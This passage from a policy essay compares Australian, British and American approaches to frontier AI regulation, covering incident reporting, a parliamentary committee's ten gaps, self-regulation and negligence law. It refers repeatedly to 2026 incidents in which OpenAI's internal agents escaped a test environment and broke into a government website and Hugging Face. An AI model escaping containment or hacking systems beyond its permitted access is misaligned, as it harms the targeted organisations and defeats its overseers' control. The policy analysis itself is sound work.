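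Incident reporting is new mainly in who receives the report and what happens if a company doesn't send one. OpenAI eventually reported the June break-in, but to an inbox for the general public. The news then spent nine days inside the government, and a single regulator with staff on duty would have saved several of them. Home affairs minister Tony Burke wants reports to come "immediately", but the length of the deadline matters less than when the clock starts. It could start when a careful company would have found the incident, though a regulator would have trouble proving when that was.

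Operators of critical infrastructure in Australia already have to report their most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours, which makes the victim responsible for reporting. Services Australia couldn't have reported the June incident because it didn't know that anyone had broken in, and only OpenAI had the agent's records. This is a strong argument for placing the duty to report on the developer.

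The penalties are the clearest break with the guidance. The government has promised that they will be "significant" but has given no amount.

Two of the duties might have prevented the June incident itself. A serious risk assessment of internal agents could have led OpenAI to restrict their internet access, and a security duty that covered development would have required some form of containment. Outside evaluators might have missed the problem if they had tested only the public model with its safeguards on.

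White's account includes no maximum level of risk for companies. If the bill doesn't set one either, each developer will still choose its own limit, as under ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's draft risk standard, and the regulator will check whether the developer kept to it.

The duties also do little for people harmed by ordinary AI systems. The compulsory guardrails that the government set aside in December 2025 would have covered deployers in high-risk settings, such as an employer with a biased hiring tool. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Neely notes that the duty still applies when a human reviews the output. The duty is broad, but a rejected applicant would have to read the employer's privacy policy to benefit from it,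 and would then know only that the company uses such a program.

### Ten gaps in British law

Britain tests frontier models better than Australia does and has no more law on them. The House of Commons committee on business and technology published its proposals eight days after the Australian announcement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps:

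1. Nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable.
2. The government has no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal use before release are too weak.
5. Companies don't have to produce evidence of safety before they release a model.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt a deployment.
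8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate ways to get compensation.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Gaps 3, 4 and 6 correspond closely to the Australian duties. The committee goes further on the first gap, arguing that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable, rather than each company. This would address an omission in nearly every earlier framework, but it is the hardest recommendation to carry out. A minister would have to set a limit on, for example, how much help an AI model may give with a pathogen, and defend that limit after an attack.

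The seventh gap is that when the AI Security Institute (AISI) and a developer disagree, the developer currently makes the final decision. A power to stop a release would settle such disagreements, and White does not mention one for the Australian regulator. The power would be limited because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Britain could keep a foreign model out of British products, but it couldn't prevent the developer from training it or publishing its weights.

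The committee thinks no single law would be enough. It wants targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention, which Britain could promote when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. A general duty would cover dangers that nobody has thought to list, so it would have been useful in June. But companies couldn't know in advance exactly what the duty requires.

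The committee presents all this as a way to increase the use of AI, arguing that people won't adopt what they don't trust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but these don't show how much of that gain depends on regulation. The claim about trust is plausible after a summer in which AI agents escaped, though companies were adopting AI quickly before any of these rules existed.

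Another parliamentary committee had reached a similar conclusion by looking at human rights. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a new law and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wants people to know when AI plays a part in decisions about them and to have redress when something goes wrong. The business committee includes digital rights in its plan, but the ten gaps it lists are mostly about frontier models, so a government could close most of them without helping the rejected job applicant.

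AISI has taken a more cautious line. Its October agenda aims for best practice that companies adopt voluntarily, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute has good reason to be cautious because companies may share more with a scientific partner than with an inspector who can fine them. The business committee also values that cooperation, but says that AISI is not a regulator and that goodwill does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents.

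### American agreements and a proposed floor

The US government has so far preferred agreements with companies to legal duties. Its Super Intelligence Force has an accord with six developers, and the industry might get a self-regulatory body. This approach fits the official aim of protecting American developers from burdensome regulation. A practical advantage is that the people writing the rules would understand the technology and could change the rules quickly.

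The success of a self-regulatory body would depend mostly on what it could do to members that broke the rules. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, can fine a firm or expel it from the business, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. Responsible Care had no such sanctions in its first decade, and its results on pollution were poor. Even the nuclear industry's own inspectors needed the federal regulator to shut down Peach Bottom. Because the accord has only six developers, each would also be judging its direct competitors. That might make them strict with one another, or they might agree on rules that suit all six and burden anyone trying to catch up.

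Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes federal standards that cannot fall below earlier ones. The proposal has clear appeal after the White House told NIST to rewrite its framework. A new administration could add or tighten requirements but couldn't quietly remove those it disliked. Companies would also benefit, because the money they spent on meeting a standard would not be wasted after an election.

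A floor works well for requirements that only go up or down. If the deadline for reporting an incident is five days, ten days is clearly weaker. A floor is much harder to apply to tests. Suppose a standard requires a model to refuse 99% of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and researchers then find that the questions have leaked into training data. A new set on which good models refuse 95% might be a far better test, but the lower number would look like a weaker requirement, and a company that preferred the old test could sue. Changing a hiring standard from equal selection rates to equal opportunity would raise the same problem, since a tool can do better on one and worse on the other. The law would need to protect the level of safety, and somebody would have to judge whether a new test protected it equally well.

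### Published practice as a standard of care

Courts can turn good practice into something close to a legal duty without a new statute. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A court may take years to decide whether that is true, but foreseeability and adequate safeguards are central to the law of negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

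No statute spells out what reasonable care means for a company running AI agents, so a court has to ask what a careful developer would have done in the same position. As evidence, lawyers can produce the British government's 2023 list of company practices, the commitments OpenAI made in Seoul, the NIST profile, the EU's code and the company's own safety framework. Expert witnesses then argue about whether serious developers follow these documents in practice. A document that a company signed voluntarily can therefore affect whether it pays damages.

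Published practice is evidence of reasonable care, but following it doesn't guarantee that a company wins a lawsuit. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, from 1932. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the East Coast because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs had none either, but the court held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

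The parallel with 2026 is fairly close. OpenAI could argue that little published guidance covered agents escaping from an internal test, and that NIST issued its practices for such incidents only afterwards. California could reply that isolating dangerous software is an old technique in computer security, whether or not AI companies had written it into their frameworks.

In a later case Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A precaution is reasonable if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose closer monitoring of agents costs a developer $2 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $300 million incident from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is 0.02 × $300 million = $6 million, so the developer should have paid for the monitoring. If the monitoring only reduces the chance to 2.5%, the saving is $1.5 million and the precaution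 isn't worth its cost. Nobody can estimate those percentages well for frontier models, which is one reason courts rely so much on what other companies do.

The Medicare incident might also matter in the California case, although it happened in another country, because it came before the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't know about the incident at the time, since it only found the records afterwards. A court could still ask whether a company with reasonable monitoring would have noticed in June that one of its agents had hacked a government website, and would then have been more careful in July.

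Liability can weaken the practice itself, because lawyers may advise a company to promise less in its safety framework if each promise can be used as evidence in court. Lawyers gave similar advice about datasheets, telling their designers not to ask engineers about legal compliance. California's rules of evidence remove part of the problem, because a plaintiff generally can't use safety improvements that a company made after an accident to prove that it was negligent before. OpenAI could therefore strengthen its controls without admitting fault.

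Lawsuits also come only after someone has been harmed, and the victim must be able to show what caused the harm. Most victims cannot afford to investigate a frontier developer, but the state of California can. New statutory duties would also help victims who sue, because in California breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence, and the company then has to show that it acted reasonably.

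### The case against early mandates

The scientific objection to early legal duties is that they could lock in immature testing methods. NIST and AISI are still working out how to test models, and if a legislature had required the best test available in 2024, companies would now have to run a bad one. Laws are slow to correct, and some companies that have built departments around a test will resist replacing it.

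This objection is strong against pass marks and much weaker against some of the other duties. A company doesn't need a mature science of evaluation to tell a government that its agent has hacked a website, or to publish a safety framework, as the larger developers have done for years. A law can require companies to give evaluators access and leave the testing methods to guidance that an institute can revise every few months. The objection is also an argument for delaying the committee's first proposal, an official limit on risk, but the drawback of delay is that each company sets its own limit in the meantime.

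Most of the duties would fall on a few very large companies that already do much of the work, so the direct cost to them is probably modest. The cost would weigh more on a new developer, particularly if the definition of "frontier" included companies a year behind the leaders. Companies may also choose not to release models in Australia. Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Australia is a far smaller market. But companies that want to build data centres in Australia have a reason to stay on good terms with its government.

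Britain's AISI briefly lost access to new American models in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold them until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days. The arrangement was entirely voluntary at the time, so avoiding compulsion did not protect AISI's access. This weakens the argument opponents of a mandate could make that a British law would endanger the good relations with Washington and the companies on which that access depends.

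A legal power would have changed the companies' position in September but might not have solved the problem. A developer that received an American request and a British order could have told the White House that it had no choice. If the White House had also issued an order, the company would have had to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain. The 17 days did relatively little damage as far as anyone has reported, but a developer can release a model in less time, in which case AISI would have been testing it after the public had it.
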